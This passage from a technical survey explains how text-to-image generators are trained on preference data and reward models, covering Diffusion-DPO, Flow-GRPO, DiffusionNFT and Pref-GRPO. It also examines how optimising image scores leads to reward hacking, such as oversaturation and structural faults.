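Order bias can systematically distort the rewards. Suppose a program always shows the lower-numbered image first, and the judge picks the first image whenever two seem equally good. In a group of 24 nearly equal images, the first would win all 23 of its comparisons and the last would win none. The generator would then receive its strongest reward for an image only because it was numbered first. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise without requiring more comparisons.

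### How the alternatives compare

The table gives accuracy on the text-to-image part of MMRB2, as the developers of the newer methods report it.

| Method | What it judges | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv3 | One image | 58.5–60.2% |
| AutoRubric-T2I with Qwen3-VL-8B | One image | 62.5% |
| Bai and colleagues' judge | One image | 67.9% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, 8 billion parameters | Two images | 69.2% |
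| Gemini 3 Flash without a learned rubric | Two images | 70.8% |
| AutoRubric-T2I with Gemini 3 Flash | One image | 71.4% |

HPSv3 has a range because three papers tested the same model and got different results, so a gap of a point or two between other rows may mean nothing. Bai and colleagues also report 74.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, a larger general model. Explicit criteria clearly helped the small judge. With Gemini 3 Flash, learned rubrics added almost nothing to pairwise accuracy, but the judge reached that accuracy with one score per image, which makes a strong judge much more efficient to use on large groups of images.

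### Selected by one score, graded by another

If several scores all measure human preference well, an image selected by one should also do well on the others. Kim and Mills (2026) compared the four scores this way in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*. A diffusion model's starting noise affects the quality of the picture, so they trained small networks to predict the HPSv2 score from the prompt and the noise alone. For each of 100 prompts, they used a network to select the noise sample with the highest predicted score out of 100. They then generated a picture from that sample with SDXL and used all four scores to compare it with a picture generated from unselected noise.

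With the best of three network designs, the selected picture scored higher on HPSv2 for 58 prompts, on HPSv3 for 61, on PickScore for 56 and on ImageReward for 43. All four scores improved on 16 prompts with this design, and on 12 and 14 prompts with the other two.

In the same counts, any two of HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore agreed on whether the selected picture was better for 67 or 68 prompts out of 100. ImageReward agreed with them on 54 to 59, not far above the 50 or so expected by chance. The selection was weak, since even HPSv2 improved on little more than half the prompts, so most of these pairs were probably close in quality. But close pairs are common in training, and the choice of score determines many of their labels.

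Scores can be useful even when they show low agreement with each other. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select from many versions of an image, human raters preferred the selected image to the generator's ordinary output 71% of the time. In another comparison, human raters preferred images selected using ImageReward to randomly selected ones 77% of the time. In both cases the images to select from were varied, so the differences between them were larger and easier to detect.

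When images are close in quality, the scores can favor one with the wrong number of objects. For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", two of Kim and Mills's selection methods produced pictures with four dogs. PickScore gave its highest score to a picture with three, and ImageReward ranked one of the correct pictures last.

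## How a comparison changes the generator

The signals described so far are comparisons between two outputs or scores for a single output. Training has to turn them into small changes to the generator's weights, of which a large image model has billions. For language models, direct preference optimization (DPO) can do this using only the comparisons. But DPO needs the probability of each finished output, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model.

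### The method for text

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The generator $p$ should earn a high reward without moving far from the base model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the generator's outputs. It is zero while the generator still behaves like the base model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best generator is

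$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log (p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and put the result back into the objective. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. Only the second term depends on $p$, and it is largest when $p = p^*$. Suppose the base model gives two answers with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$ the best generator gives the better answer 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99% of the time.

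Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output. But two outputs for the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues insert that difference into the Bradley–Terry model and put the generator being trained, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$. For a winner $y^w$ and a loser $y^l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right).$$

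This is the loss for fitting a reward model, except that the score of an output is $\beta$ times the log of its probability relative to the base model. If $z$ is the expression in the large brackets, each pair affects the weights in proportion to $\sigma(-z)$. This factor is close to 1 when the generator ranks the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 when it ranks the pair clearly correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause a language model to degenerate.

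### Paths instead of pictures

Let $y_T$ be the pure noise that a diffusion model starts from, $y_{T-1}, y_{T-2}, \dots$ the intermediate images and $y_0$ the finished picture. The intractable sum over noise paths is then the integral

$$p_\theta(y_0 \mid x) = \int p_\theta(y_{0:T} \mid x)\, dy_{1:T},$$

and each intermediate image contains as many numbers as the finished one. A differential equation offers another way to get the likelihood, but Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, point out that solving it takes a great deal of computation. Gradients that pass through the entire process can also vanish or explode.

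Diffusion-DPO, which Lai and colleagues derive in full, compares paths instead of pictures. Each denoising step draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the network computes, so the probability of one particular path is a product of known terms. The trained generator and the base model start from the same noise distribution, and therefore

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(y_{0:T} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{0:T} \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x)} .$$

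A preference dataset contains finished pictures but not the paths that led to them. In principle, the loss should average over all the paths by which the current generator could have reached each picture, but sampling those paths takes a lot of compute, and they change whenever the weights do. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished picture $y_0$, as in ordinary diffusion training, to get $y_t = \alpha_t y_0 + s_t \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ and $s_t$ are known constants. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as approximating the reverse process with the forward one.

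The sum over steps is still expensive, because $T$ is often in the hundreds. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is at most the average of its values:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t\right) \le \mathbb{E}_t\left[-\log \sigma(\beta T \Delta_t)\right].$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the winner's log-ratio at step $t$ minus the loser's, and the average on the right runs over a step chosen at random. Training can therefore work on one random step at a time and lower an upper bound on the loss for the whole path. (Strictly, the bound holds only for this part of the derivation. The swap of forward for reverse paths is an approximation in an unknown direction.)

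The last step turns the log-ratios into errors. Both models use the same variance at each step, so the log-ratio depends only on how far each model's predicted mean lies from the right one. That distance is proportional to the error in predicting the noise $\varepsilon$. On average over $y_{t-1}$, the log-ratio equals $-\lambda_t\,\ell$, where $\lambda_t$ is a positive constant and

$$\ell = \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(y_t, x)\|^2 - \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_t, x)\|^2 .$$

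The quantity $\ell$ is the trained generator's denoising error minus the base model's, so a negative value means that training has improved the denoising of this picture. With $\lambda_t$ absorbed into $\beta$, the loss takes the form that Zarei, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentComp*, use:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta T\,(\ell^w - \ell^l)\right)\right].$$

In each training step, the program takes a prompt with its winning and losing pictures, chooses a noise level, and adds noise to both pictures. Lai and colleagues use the same noise for both, which makes the comparison less erratic. The generator and a frozen copy of the base model each predict the noise in both pictures, and the four errors give $\ell^w$ and $\ell^l$. The program generates no new pictures and calls no reward model. For flow-matching models, *ColorFLUX* (2026) gives the same loss but replaces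 the predicted noise with a predicted velocity, the direction from picture to noise.

The method needs only stored pairs, so it can use the votes in Pick-a-Pic directly, but those pictures came from other generators. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) argues that DPO assumes pairs that resemble the generator's own outputs. If they don't, training may target faults that this generator never makes. Rafailov and colleagues recognised a similar mismatch for text, and when the model that produced the pairs isn't available, they first train the base model on the preferred answers. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), D3PO, a relative of Diffusion-DPO, avoids part of the problem by taking its noisy images from the generator's own denoising.

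### When the winner gets worse

The loss depends only on the gap between $\ell^w$ and $\ell^l$. The table shows what this allows when $\beta T = 100$, a value chosen for illustration.

| Change in the winner's error, $\ell^w$ | Change in the loser's error, $\ell^l$ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.313 |
| +0.01 | +0.05 | 0.018 |

In the last row, the generator denoises the winner worse than the base model did, but its error on the loser has risen by more. The loss is therefore far lower than in the second row, where the generator's error on the winner fell.

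This isn't unusual. A squared error can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so there is usually more room to widen the gap by raising the loser's error. The two pictures also answer the same prompt and pass through the same weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors. A small step meant to lower the winner's error and raise the loser's moves the weights along $-(g_w - g_l)$, and the winner's error then changes in proportion to $-\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$. If the loser's gradient is three times as long as the winner's and lies at 60 degrees to it, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is $1.5\,\|g_w\|^2$ and the winner's error rises. To prevent this, the loser's part of the step would have to shrink to two-thirds of its size or less. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) proposes an update that guarantees, to first order, that the winner's error doesn't rise.

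Language models show the same effect. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test data and found that the average likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must go to answers that nobody compared, and nothing in the loss ensures that those are good. They may still be good, since a generator can model a mediocre winner less well because it now makes better pictures. But *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that DPO and two related methods drifted substantially away from the region where realistic images lie. It also reports that its own method stayed close to that region, as would be expected from a paper proposing a method, but the drift of the other methods is consistent with the shift in probability described above.

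The logistic function limits the damage somewhat. In the last row of the table, $\sigma(-4)$ is 0.018, so the pair has almost stopped affecting the weights. Lai and colleagues end their derivation with a simpler loss, a weighted average of $\ell^w - \ell^l$ without the logistic function. With that loss, a pair's effect on the weights isn't scaled down as the loser's error grows, which resembles the unweighted version that caused trouble for Rafailov and colleagues.

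### Training on a score

Unlike Diffusion-DPO, the other methods score pictures that the generator produces during training, so their signal measures the generator's current faults.

The most direct way is to differentiate the score. If the reward model is a neural network, its gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score, and the chain rule carries that gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. DRaFT, from 2023, does this through the whole chain or only its last few steps. The shorter version saves memory and avoids multiplying long strings of derivatives. ReFL, which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, stops at a randomly chosen late step, estimates the finished picture from there, and passes the gradient through that step alone. Both methods need a differentiable score, so they can't use a person's click or a judge's written verdict.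 The generator can also exploit the score's blind spots as directly as the pixel-by-pixel optimisers did in the experiments on perceptual distances.

DDPO, also from 2023, needs only a number for each picture. It treats denoising as a sequence of decisions, a view that Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, set out in the language of reinforcement learning. The state is the current noisy image, its noise level and the prompt. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward arrives after the last step. The gradient of the expected reward is then

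$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x)\right].$$

The program no longer has to compute the intractable integral, because it generated the picture itself and recorded the path. It only has to make the random choices along that path more likely if the picture scored well and less likely if it scored badly.

Flow-matching models pose an extra difficulty, since they usually denoise without randomness. Once the starting noise is fixed, so is the picture, and there are no choices to make more or less likely. Flow-GRPO adds some, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, explain. It replaces the deterministic rule $dy_t = v_\theta\,dt$ with

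$$dy_t = \left(v_\theta + \frac{g_t^2}{2t}\left(y_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\right)\right)dt + g_t\, dw_t ,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, $dw_t$ is fresh random noise and $g_t$ sets its strength. The expression $y_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of the noise in the current image. The rule removes a little more of that noise at each step to make up for what it adds, so with an accurate generator the images at each noise level keep the same distribution as before.

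Flow-GRPO generates a group of $G$ pictures for one prompt and gives picture $i$ an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{sd}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

where $R_i$ is its score and sd is the standard deviation. Training makes the steps behind a picture with a positive advantage more likely and those behind a negative one less likely. It ignores any further gain once the probability of a step has moved outside a narrow range around its old value, and a KL penalty discourages the generator from drifting away from the base model.

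DiffusionNFT, from 2025, drops the path probabilities as well. The program generates pictures, scales their rewards to numbers $r$ between 0 and 1, and adds noise to the finished pictures, as Diffusion-DPO does. Let $v$ be the correct velocity for a noised picture, $v_{\text{old}}$ the prediction of the generator that made it, and $u = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$ the change since then. For a positive constant $\kappa$, the loss is

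$$r\,\|v_{\text{old}} + \kappa u - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v_{\text{old}} - \kappa u - v\|^2 .$$

The first term uses a positive prediction, which contains the change, and the second uses a negative prediction, which contains the same change reversed. When $r = 1$, training moves the generator towards reproducing the picture. When $r = 0$, training fits the negative prediction to the picture, which moves the generator away from it. Expanding the squares shows that the best change for a single example is $u = (2r-1)(v - v_{\text{old}})/\kappa$. A picture with $r = ½$ therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, and even the worst picture moves it only a finite distance, whereas the loser's term in Diffusion-DPO sets no such limit.

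| Method | What the signal must supply | New pictures during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion-DPO | A winner and a loser | None |
| ReFL, DRaFT | A differentiable score | Yes, with gradients kept for some steps |
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO | Any number per picture | Yes, with every random step recorded |
| DiffusionNFT | A number from 0 to 1 per picture | Yes, by any sampling method |

### Four nearly equal scores

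Suppose a reward model gives four pictures scores of 0.310, 0.311, 0.312 and 0.313. Flow-GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.3115, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.0011, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a group of near-ties and a group with a clear winner.

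Wang, Li and colleagues call the result an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking. Reward models such as HPSv2 often give tightly clustered scores to similar pictures. The advantages in any group have a standard deviation of one, so a group with clustered scores produces advantages of the same size as other groups, which is harmful if the ranking within the group is mostly error. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that the update grows in proportion to one over the standard deviation, but this assumes that the gaps between scores stay the same, and they shrink when the scores cluster.

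Whether a gap of 0.003 is mostly error depends on the score's unit. In a formula like PickScore's with a constant of 100, a gap of 0.003 means the model predicts that 57% of people will choose the higher-scoring picture, which is weak evidence. This can be checked by measuring how often people agree with the score at that gap.

### Win rates within the group

Wang, Li and colleagues replace the score with a win rate in their method, Pref-GRPO. It counts pairwise wins within the group, as UnifiedReward-Flex does, and otherwise follows Flow-GRPO. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open flow-matching model, on 5,000 prompts with eight pictures per prompt. Their own test, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check details of each picture. GenEval, an older test, checks properties such as the number, colour and position of objects.

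| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The fifth row is the most informative because it changes the form of the reward but keeps the reward model. Pref-GRPO scores 5.8 points higher on UniGenBench than training on plain UnifiedReward scores, but the switch to win rates accounts for only 0.7 of those points. The other 5.1 came with the pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which may simply be a better judge. Wang, Li and colleagues nevertheless call the relative objective the key stabilising factor, based on sample pictures. Training on UnifiedReward scores made pictures unnaturally dark, and using win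 rates from the same scores greatly reduced this drift.

Win rates might help for a reason other than the one given, because they cap the gain from an extreme score and so would slow down a generator that was learning to exploit one. A strict ranking of four pictures yields win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which normalise to ±1.34 and ±0.45, the same advantages that the ordinary method gives for evenly spaced scores. The two methods differ when one picture scores far above the rest. With scores of 0.310, 0.311, 0.312 and 0.340, the last picture receives an advantage of 1.73 under the ordinary method and 1.34 under win rates. In a group of eight, the highest possible advantages are 2.65 and 1.53 respectively.

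Pairwise comparisons don't solve the problem of near-ties. Suppose a judge compares every pair among four identical pictures and decides each comparison by a coin toss. The six wins can't divide evenly among four pictures, so one or more always come out ahead, and normalisation gives the result full weight. In three cases out of eight, the coin tosses produce a complete ranking with no ties.

To test robustness to noise, Wang, Li and colleagues reversed each verdict with a probability of 10%, and the UniGenBench result fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. They describe 10% as roughly the rate at which people disagree about images, but ImageReward's annotators disagreed on about 35% of pairs. The test also covers only independent random errors, which tend to cancel over many comparisons. It doesn't cover errors that consistently favour one kind of image, such as those of a judge that likes dark pictures.

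The extra comparisons take less time than one might expect from their number. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with eight pictures per group, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with sixteen. This ran on a separate set of processors that handled many requests at once. The reported number of requests corresponds to one query per pair, so asking in both orders to check for position bias would add to these times.

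All the results in the table come from automatic evaluation. Gemini matched the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 sampled checks. For picture quality, the evidence is weaker. Pref-GRPO had the highest average on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, none of which took part in training. But the generator trained on HPSv2 also beat the base model on all three, while its pictures were becoming garishly oversaturated. (The next section deals with damage of this kind.)

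### One verdict for every step

A verdict such as "the left picture is better" is one bit, but training applies it to dozens of denoising steps, which creates the credit assignment problem of reinforcement learning. Flow-GRPO gives every step the advantage computed for the finished picture. Diffusion-DPO treats the winner as the winner at every noise level, but *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the order of preference can differ between levels. For example, a picture may have the better composition at an early step but lose because a malformed hand appears near the end. Training then pushes the generator away from the composition as well as the hand.

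One remedy is to score the intermediate images. An ordinary reward model can't evaluate a noisy image, so at each step the program must first estimate the clean image and decode it into pixels. The 2025 paper instead proposes using the diffusion model itself as the reward model, since it already works with noisy images in their compressed form.

Yang and colleagues use a single verdict for each pair but give the early steps more weight. These steps set the outline of a picture, and people tend to check the outline and its match to the prompt before the details. For each update, Yang and colleagues choose a step with probability proportional to $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $t$ counts from the noisiest step. With 50 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first ten receive 65% of the updates instead of 20%. With $\gamma = 1$, every step counts equally, as in the loss for the whole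 path. The reported results are competitive with strong alternatives. But the method assumes that early steps deserve more credit in every pair, and for the malformed hand it gives the most weight to the wrong steps.

### One verdict for every region

The same problem arises across the picture. *Seeing What Matters* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViPO, which multiplies the advantage $A_i$ of a picture by a map of weights, so that position $p$ receives $M(p)\,A_i$. To build the map, ViPO takes the features of each patch of the picture from a pretrained vision network, usually DINOv2, finds the three directions in which they vary most, and combines these into a single map meant to highlight the main subject. Low values along the three directions receive high weights because they often mark the subject, but this is not guaranteed, since the sign of each direction is arbitrary.

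ViPO uses a map to set how strongly each region of a picture counts in training, but the direction of the update is the same everywhere. Ni and colleagues chose this to prevent conflicting updates within one picture. Raters don't mark any regions. Suppose a portrait with a fine face and six fingers on one hand has an advantage of −1, and the map has values of 1.5 on the person and 0.5 on the wall behind. Training then pushes the generator away from the face and the hand equally, and three times as hard as from the wall. The map can therefore give the subject more weight, but it can't show which part of the subject made the picture lose the comparison.

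They trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 scores and compared ViPO with DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO.

| Version | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.312 | 22.70 | 1.15 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.320 | 22.60 | 1.04 |
| ViPO with DINOv2 map | 0.332 | 22.83 | 1.19 |
| ViPO with equal weights everywhere | 0.304 | 22.20 | 0.95 |

ViPO improved on the base model on all three scores, while DanceGRPO raised its training reward but scored below the base model on the other two. Ni and colleagues call the version with equal weights, in the last row, theoretically equivalent to the original method, yet it did worse than DanceGRPO and even finished below the base model on the score it was trained to raise. They attribute this to extra variance from handling each position separately. Their results also varied erratically with the amount of smoothing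 applied to the map, with a training reward of 0.333 for no smoothing, 0.306 for a little and 0.332 for more. Some of the differences between versions may therefore be due to chance, and repeated runs would be needed to tell how much the map contributes.

Developers can also assign credit through the choice of pairs. Zarei and colleagues make the losing pictures by editing the winner. A language model with image tools generates a picture for a prompt, checks it by putting questions to a second model, and corrects it until every detail fits. It then changes one or more details, such as the colour of a hat or the number of cups, to produce near-copies that no longer match the prompt. If the program adds the same noise to both pictures, their errors largely cancel wherever the pictures are identical, so most of the gap between $\ell^w$ and $\ell^l$ comes from the edited details, even though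 the verdict is still one bit.

On T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts with several objects and attributes, this training raised FLUX's score from 0.77 to 0.87 for colours, from 0.62 to 0.74 for numbers of objects and from 0.27 to 0.47 for spatial relations. These gains may not come entirely from the near-identical pairs, because Zarei and colleagues also scale $\beta$ between 50 and 100 according to how many small edits separate the pictures, and their winning pictures had already passed several rounds of checking and correction. The approach works only for faults that an editing program can introduce on demand. Such a program can produce a picture with the wrong number of cups, but dull light or an awkward pose would be much harder to isolate in a single edit.

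## What happens when an image score is optimised

Developers who train an image generator on a score, and not on fresh human votes, rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The score predicts which of two existing images people will choose.
2. It stays accurate on the images that the generator produces as training raises the score.
3. It covers everything people care about in the images.

If all three premises hold, raising the score improves the images. The accuracy figures for PickScore, HPSv3 and similar scores support only the first, and a score can pass every accuracy test and still ruin a generator trained to raise it.

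Suppose people's enjoyment of a picture depends only on its colourfulness $c$ and equals $2c - c^2$, which rises until $c = 1$ and then falls. Every picture in the voting data has $c$ between 0 and 1. A reward model that learns $r = c$ ranks all of these pictures correctly, so no test on them can reveal a fault. Training a generator on this score then raises $c$, and the pictures improve until $c = 1$. At $c = 2$, people enjoy them no more than a grey picture. At $c = 3$, people enjoy them much less than that, although the score is three times as high as at $c = 1$.

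### One generator, several rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and produces images, on different rewards in separate runs. For each run, they tracked the scores not used in training. One run used HPS (here HPSv2). Another used GDino, which checks for the objects in the prompt with an object detector. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth combined HPS and GDino.

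Each reward mostly raised its own kind of score. Training on HPS raised HPS and an aesthetic score but lowered GDino and ORM, while training on GDino or ORM did the reverse. PickScore and two other general scores didn't rise consistently under any reward. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated scenes, and the object rewards produced plain scenes with the requested object in the middle. Training on the combined rewards was more stable, but the pictures were still too saturated.

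Whether the pictures got worse overall is less clear and seems to have depended on how good the generator already was. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the results on WISE, a test whose prompts require knowledge of the world (for "traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", the picture should show mooncakes). ArtifactReward, which appears in two rows of the table, is their own addition.

| Generator | Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
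| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| | HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The small generator improved in all three respects when trained on HPS alone, a less bleak result than the paper's discussion suggests. The larger generator's images became prettier but less realistic. Results with DISTS were similar in the experiments on perceptual distances, where it was a good target for repairing blurred pictures but a bad one for altering pictures that were already fine.

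### A bent tennis racket

Structural faults appeared under all four rewards, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the scores could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but only one had a visible structural fault. The table shows how often each score ranked the clean image higher, counting ties as half.

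| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. HPS is within that range, and the aesthetic score is slightly below it. The object rewards mostly returned ties, as expected, because an object detector still recognises a bent racket as a racket.

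The 53% shows that training a generator on HPS does little to discourage the kinds of faults people labelled in these images. It isn't quite an error rate for HPS as a predictor of choices, because people were labelling faults rather than preferences, and a voter might well pick the picture with better light and a slightly bent racket.

ArtifactReward is a vision-language judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that answers a single question about the image. Its score is the probability of "no" relative to both answers,

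$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}} .$$

The starting question was, in effect, whether the image contained unrealistic artefacts. A program then showed a language model the images the judge had got wrong, had it explain the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best predicted the human labels. After several rounds, the question listed irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and included an instruction to ignore deliberate styles. This took only about 200 labelled samples. The 80% figure may be somewhat too high, because the tuning used the same kind of images as the test.

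When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS, realism rose sharply for both generators, but aesthetic quality fell somewhat. For the larger generator, though, adding GDino to HPS raised GPT-4o's overall grade more (from 0.451 to 0.516) than adding ArtifactReward did (to 0.488). WISE gives 70% of the weight to matching the prompt, so which addition works better depends partly on how the test weights each fault.

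### The same votes, different faults

If a reward model goes wrong under optimisation, the cause might be the votes it learned from. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison because it trains a new reward model on the same mixture of preference data as HPSv3. The new model is built on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whereas HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model. It adds a little noise to the generator's compressed form of the picture, extracts the generator's internal features at four depths, and uses a small network to turn them into a score.

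The reward models DiT-Reward and HPSv3 are almost equally accurate on existing images. DiT-Reward matches 77.6% of the choices in HPSv3's test set, 0.7 percentage points more than HPSv3 does, and its lead on HPSv2's test set is 0.2 points. Yang, Ma and colleagues then used each model to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, keeping the other settings the same.

Both runs ended in reward hacking, with stiff frontal poses, invented details and images that followed the prompt less closely. HPSv3 pushed the generator towards strong saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colours and shapes. DiT-Reward preserved the structure of the scene better but led to muted colours, unrequested faces and a weaker match to the prompt. People's votes determine a score only for the kinds of pictures they voted on. For other pictures, the score depends on what the underlying network learned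 earlier, which differed between the two networks.

During training on DiT-Reward, the generator's average DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. DiT-Reward learned its scores with the Bradley–Terry loss, so a gap of 6.0, taken at face value, means that people would choose the new picture over the old one 99.75% of the time. GPT-5, which graded the pictures from 1 to 10 every 60 steps, gave the untrained generator 7.29 and the one trained on DiT-Reward an average of 7.41. The generator trained on HPSv3 averaged 7.18, below where it had started. Gemini 3 Flash graded both trained generators above the untrained one, with 6.53 before training and averages of 7.02 for DiT-Reward and 6.61 for HPSv3. Both judges are models, but they would have to be very wrong for 99.75% to be plausible.

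### Five million votes

The reward models may have had too little data. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, at a scale few others could match. Most of the team work at Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena and a similar leaderboard for image generators. They trained a pointwise reward model on about five million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, that compared pictures from more than 100 generators. They then used DiffusionNFT to train two open generators: FLUX.2-dev, which has 32 billion parameters, and Ideogram-4, which has 9.3 billion and was the highest-ranked open model on Arena's leaderboard.

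Two rubric rewards supplemented the preference score. For the faithfulness reward, a language model turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, and a vision-language judge answered them for each picture. Some questions depend on others, so if the picture has no cat, the question about the cat's colour is automatically marked "no". The constraint reward penalises things in the picture that the prompt didn't ask for. It applies only when the prompt is strict, as in a request for a pixel-art spaceship with no background. With a looser prompt such as "cat in red moccasins", a developer would usually want the generator to invent the rest.

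Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compared images from each trained generator with images from its base model on 1,000 prompts, viewing each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained generator won. For FLUX.2-dev, the 95% intervals are about ±2.5 percentage points.

| Training signal | FLUX.2-dev, Gemini | FLUX.2-dev, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram-4, Gemini | Ideogram-4, GPT-5.4 |
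| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% | – | – |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 62.3% |

(Ideogram-4 tended to lose its ability to write legible text during training, so all its runs also included a reward for that.)

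After training with a reward based only on five million votes, FLUX.2-dev was level with its base model according to one judge and worse according to the other. Ideogram-4, which started out stronger, lost about three in four comparisons. As the reward rose, the generator's faithfulness to the prompt fell below the base model's and kept falling. Ban and colleagues attribute this to using a single score, which lets an easy gain in looks make up for a missing object, as in the umbrella example.

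Training on faithfulness alone did worse still on FLUX.2-dev, because the pictures lost detail and atmosphere that no question covered. Combining the two rewards worked much better than using either alone, but it also led the generator to overdo things. When a prompt asked for toys visible only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because this made "yes" answers more likely. The constraint reward addresses this problem, but when Ban and colleagues applied it to every prompt, backgrounds went flat and Gemini's figure for FLUX.2-dev fell from 64.2% to 60.5%.

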